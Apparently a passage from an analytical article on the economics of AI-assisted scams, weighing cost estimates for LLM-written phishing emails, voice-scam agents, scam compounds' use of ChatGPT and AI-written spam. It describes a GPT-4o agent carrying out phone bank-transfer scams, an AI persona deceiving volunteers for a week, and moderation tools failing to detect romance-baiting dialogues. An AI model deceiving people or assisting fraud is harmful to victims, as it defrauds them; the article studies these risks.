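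In an appendix, Kang and colleagues estimate the human price a second way. In an earlier experiment, writers paid $16 an hour took about 15 minutes to write a 50-word summary, so each summary cost $4. Kang and colleagues assumed that spammers use labour five to ten times cheaper, which gives $0.40 to $0.80. They then lowered the range to $0.15 to $0.45 because emails are probably quicker to write. They present this as corroboration, but it is weak support because they don't say how much quicker. They have also explained the same range as 5 to 15 minutes of work at $1.80 an hour, which is just the call-centre estimate with a longer writing time.

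Kang and colleagues estimated that generating an email with text-davinci-003 cost $0.0064, based on its price of $0.02 per 1,000 tokens. That amount buys 320 tokens, or about 1,280 characters, which is a plausible length for an email. OpenAI hadn't yet published a price for ChatGPT, so they used a public estimate of about $0.0003 per token and arrived at $0.016.

The two figures can't be for the same email. At $0.0003 per token, $0.016 pays for only 53 tokens, or about two sentences. An email of 320 tokens would cost $0.096, almost exactly the human price, so on this estimate ChatGPT would have saved a scammer almost nothing.

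The discrepancy soon stopped mattering, because OpenAI began selling ChatGPT through its API and the researchers updated the cost to $0.00064 per email, a tenth of the price with text-davinci-003. That is 156 times less than $0.10 and about 700 times less than $0.45. The 2024 abstract by Kang and colleagues reports a saving of the same order, 125- to 500-fold, but doesn't show the calculation.

### What the price of an email leaves out

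If each victim brings in $100 and writing is the scammer's only expense, paying people $0.10 per email breaks even with one victim in 1,000 emails. With a model writing them at $0.0064 each, one in 15,625 is enough. A scam that would lose money if people wrote the emails could therefore be profitable with a model.

But the $0.0064 is only the cost of writing one more email once the scammer has a prompt that works. It leaves out finding targets, delivering the emails, answering replies and collecting the money. Spam filters block web domains that send too many emails, so a scammer has to keep buying new ones, which Heiding and colleagues estimate at about one cent per email. With that cent included, the break-even point is one victim in 909 emails for the human writer and one in about 6,100 for the model, and the model's advantage falls from nearly 16-fold to less than 7-fold. Cutting the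 writing cost tenfold, to $0.00064, would then move the model's break-even point only to one in about 9,400.

The comparison is also based on a person writing a new email for every recipient. A traditional spammer writes one email and sends it to thousands of people, so the writing costs almost nothing per recipient. A model saves much labour only when the emails have to differ.

Replies may matter more than any of this. In *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams* (April 2023), Schneier and Raghavan argued that scams run by humans are limited by the work of persuading people who reply. They cite the researcher Cormac Herley's 2012 explanation of why scammers sent absurd emails about Nigerian royalty. An obviously dubious email puts off everyone except the most gullible, so the scammer wastes less time on people who will back out when asked for money. If a model can handle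 the replies cheaply, the scammer can send more believable emails and talk to everyone who answers.

The prices in "Exploiting Programmatic Behavior of LLMs" support this argument. An hour of a worker's time costs $1.80, as much as 281 emails at $0.0064 each. If one recipient in 281 replied and each reply led to an hour of human conversation, the conversations would cost as much as all the emails. ChatGPT's convincing replies to a sceptic therefore matter more to a scammer's profits than its savings on the first email, although writing one good reply is much easier than sustaining weeks of conversation.

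### Measured costs and estimated profits

Czybik and colleagues measured what personalized phishing emails cost to produce. People took almost 12 hours to write 100 of them, or about seven minutes each. At $1.80 an hour, that is $0.22 per email, which is within the $0.15 to $0.45 range. The automated system produced 4,010 emails for about $120, with $20 spent on web searches and $100 on renting a graphics processor. That is just under $0.03 per email, including the research on each target.

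On these figures, the model was about seven times cheaper per email, but its emails got fewer clicks (10.0% against 24.2%). A click cost about $0.30 with the model and $0.90 with human writers, so the model was only three times cheaper per click. The saving depends heavily on the wage. At the US average of $34.55 an hour, a click from a human-written email would cost about $17. Czybik and colleagues conclude that automation surpasses manual work in both effectiveness and efficiency, but their click rates support only the claim about efficiency.

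Heiding and colleagues also estimated profits from their click-through experiment. They multiplied the chance of a click by the chance that a click leads to a payment and by an assumed gain of $136, then subtracted the cost of the scammer's time, the cent for domains and, where AI wrote the email, four cents for running the model. For the chance of payment, they used online-marketing rates, which range from 0.6% to 7.9% across industries, with a median of 2.35%. With the median rate and a world-average wage of $2.25 an hour, the results were as follows.

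| Method | Time per email | Hourly profit after wages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing | 15 min | −$0.80 |
| Human experts | 30 min | $1.20 |
| Fully automated AI | 1 min | $98.00 |
| AI with human help | 4 min 24 s | $39.70 |

Heiding and colleagues conclude that AI can make large phishing campaigns up to 50 times more profitable. The experts' emails and the automated ones got almost the same click rate, so nearly all of the difference comes from the time spent on each email. But the researchers count 30 minutes for every expert email, even though the experts in their experiment sent almost the same email to everyone. A scammer who did that could spread the half-hour over the whole mailing list, and most of AI's advantage would disappear.

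The hourly figures also leave out the cost of building the system, which Heiding and colleagues put at 260 hours, or $16,120. At the median payment rate, the scammer earns about $1.63 per automated email and recovers this cost after 9,878 targets. This assumes a click rate of 54%. At the 10.0% that Czybik and colleagues found, with everything else unchanged, the scammer would earn about $0.23 per email and need nearly 70,000 targets. At the lowest payment rate, the scammer would lose money on every email.

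Heiding and colleagues also omit the time it takes to turn a click into money, and they acknowledge that this probably makes their profit estimates too high. In 2023, Schneier, a co-author of both works, had said that the real limit on scams was much the same labour.

### The price of a scam call

Two studies from 2024 calculated the cost of whole phone conversations. In one, *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024) connected GPT-4o to a voice service and a web browser and had it attempt five scams, five times each. The most complex scam required the model to get a bank customer's login details and security code over the phone, sign in to the real bank's website and transfer money. Across all five scams, nine of the 25 attempts succeeded (36%). The successful calls cost between $0.12 and $2.51, averaging less than $0.75.

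These prices exclude failed calls. Only one of the five bank transfers worked, so if the failed calls cost as much as the successful one, the cost per success was $12.55. The researchers also played the victims and acted credulous. They tested whether the model could carry out the steps of a scam, but didn't test whether it could persuade people.

*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) includes failed calls in its cost estimates for vishing, or phishing by voice. Its automated caller, ViKing, cost about $0.39 per call, successful or not, and $0.50 to $1.16 per successful call, depending on how wary the recipient was. A commercial speech service accounted for 72% of the cost per call.

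The 2023 wage estimate fits these calls better than emails, since it came from call centres. The successful bank transfer took 183 seconds, or about $0.09 of a worker's time at $1.80 an hour, whereas the model cost $2.51. In the other four scams, Fang and colleagues spent roughly two to five times as much on the model as a worker's time would have cost. The human figure leaves out supervision and the time between calls, but at 2024 prices the automated caller did not save money for anyone who could hire people at that wage.

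### Inside the scam compounds

Some scammers have even cheaper labour. Crime syndicates in Southeast Asia hold thousands of trafficked people in compounds and force them to run romance-baiting scams. A worker befriends or courts a stranger online for weeks, and then a senior colleague pressures the victim to invest in a fake cryptocurrency platform. Schneier and Raghavan asked in 2023 whether it would be better or worse if organized crime no longer saw a need for forced workers, but so far it still uses them.

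For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 scam insiders between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly trafficking survivors, and the other 30 included team leaders, compound managers and money launderers. The researchers presented the work in August 2026 at USENIX Security, a leading computer-security conference.

They mapped one division of about 300 people in Myanmar and found that 87% of its staff used scripted conversations to find targets and win their trust. The remaining 13% extracted the money, laundered it and ran the operation. The 87%, often the headline figure, comes from a single division and is the share of staff whose work a model might take over, not the share already replaced.

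From late 2024, the researchers also asked insiders about AI, and all 34 they interviewed in this period said ChatGPT was part of their daily operations. Workers copied text in and out of it to polish their drafts, translate messages and write replies based on a victim's chat history. Some compounds were testing whether one worker could use it to keep several conversations going at once. But nobody reported a compound where a model handled all of the trust-building, let alone the whole scam. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than using a model through an API.

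A model can write an email for less than a cent, but a conversation lasting weeks uses far more tokens, partly because the model has to process earlier messages again to answer the latest one. The workers cost the syndicates little, and compounds even charge them inflated prices for amenities, which keeps them in debt.

Gressel and colleagues expect full automation eventually, as API prices fall and police pressure makes compounds harder to run. This is plausible for the scripted conversations. But the insiders consistently said that syndicates leave the final step, taking the money, to their most skilled people, because a mistake there wastes weeks of work.

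The researchers also tested whether a model could win trust as well as a person. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged WhatsApp messages with a human and an AI agent built from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, believing both to be human. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers (about ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18% (about four). The volunteers also gave the AI higher trust scores.

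This doesn't show that AI outperforms real scammers. The human partners were stand-ins from the first author's university, with six hours of training, who chatted as part of their regular work duties. Real scammers have months of practice and may face violence if they miss their quotas. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human partners recommended a puzzle app, so some volunteers may have found one app more appealing. Installing either is also a much smaller step than handing over savings. The experiment does show that a model can keep up a human persona for a week. Some volunteers had doubts along the way, but nearly all decided their partner was human.

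In a separate test, Gressel and colleagues ran 250 synthetic romance-baiting dialogues through moderation tools from OpenAI, Google and Meta, and none of the tools correctly detected any of them. OpenAI's tool flagged 18.8%, but only because it misclassified innocent messages, such as friendly teasing that it labelled harassment. The test was a hard one for these tools, because the dialogues covered only the friendly stages before the final demand for money, and the tools from OpenAI and Google look mainly for abusive language. Meta's Llama Guard 3 caught 97.6% of dialogues about tax scams and 75.6% of those about fake overpayments, but it missed romance-baiting because it assessed friendly messages one at a time. Gressel and colleagues recommend checking how a whole conversation develops, for instance whether rapid intimacy leads to talk of money.

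### AI-written text in real malicious email

Researchers have also looked for AI-written text in attackers' emails. *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) describes how the email-security company Barracuda worked with Columbia University and the University of Chicago to analyze unwanted and malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025. The researchers trained software to recognize AI-written text and measured its false alarms on emails sent before ChatGPT's release, which people almost certainly wrote. By April 2025, the software classified 51% of spam as AI-written, but only 14% of business email compromise messages, in which an attacker typically asks a senior employee to transfer money.

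If attackers mainly wanted to save on writing, one would expect them to use AI more for targeted attacks than for spam, not less. A spammer can send the same text to thousands of people, while someone targeting a finance director has to write for one reader. But a successful attack on a company can bring in so much money that a few minutes of writing hardly matter. Spammers seem to use AI for other reasons. The AI-written emails were more formal than the human-written ones and had fewer errors, but were no more urgent in tone. Some were reworded versions of one another, which could help attackers get past filters or learn which wording works best. Barracuda concludes that attackers mostly use AI to refine their emails and haven't changed their tactics.

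The security-training company Hoxhunt's figure started much lower than Barracuda's. According to Expert Insights' *AI-Generated Phishing Surges As Attackers Shift Tactics, Hoxhunt Finds* (2026), AI-written phishing made up less than 5% of the attacks Hoxhunt saw for most of 2025, then increased 14-fold late in the year. The two companies see different customers' emails and count different kinds of attack, so their figures don't necessarily conflict. Both sell protection against phishing, and neither can check directly who or what wrote an email. If the late rise was real, Barracuda's figures from April 2025 probably understate current use.

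Neither count measures how many scammers AI has replaced. If a worker in a scam compound uses ChatGPT to polish a rough draft and sends the result, a detector may well classify the message as AI-written, even though the syndicate still used a person to draft and send it.
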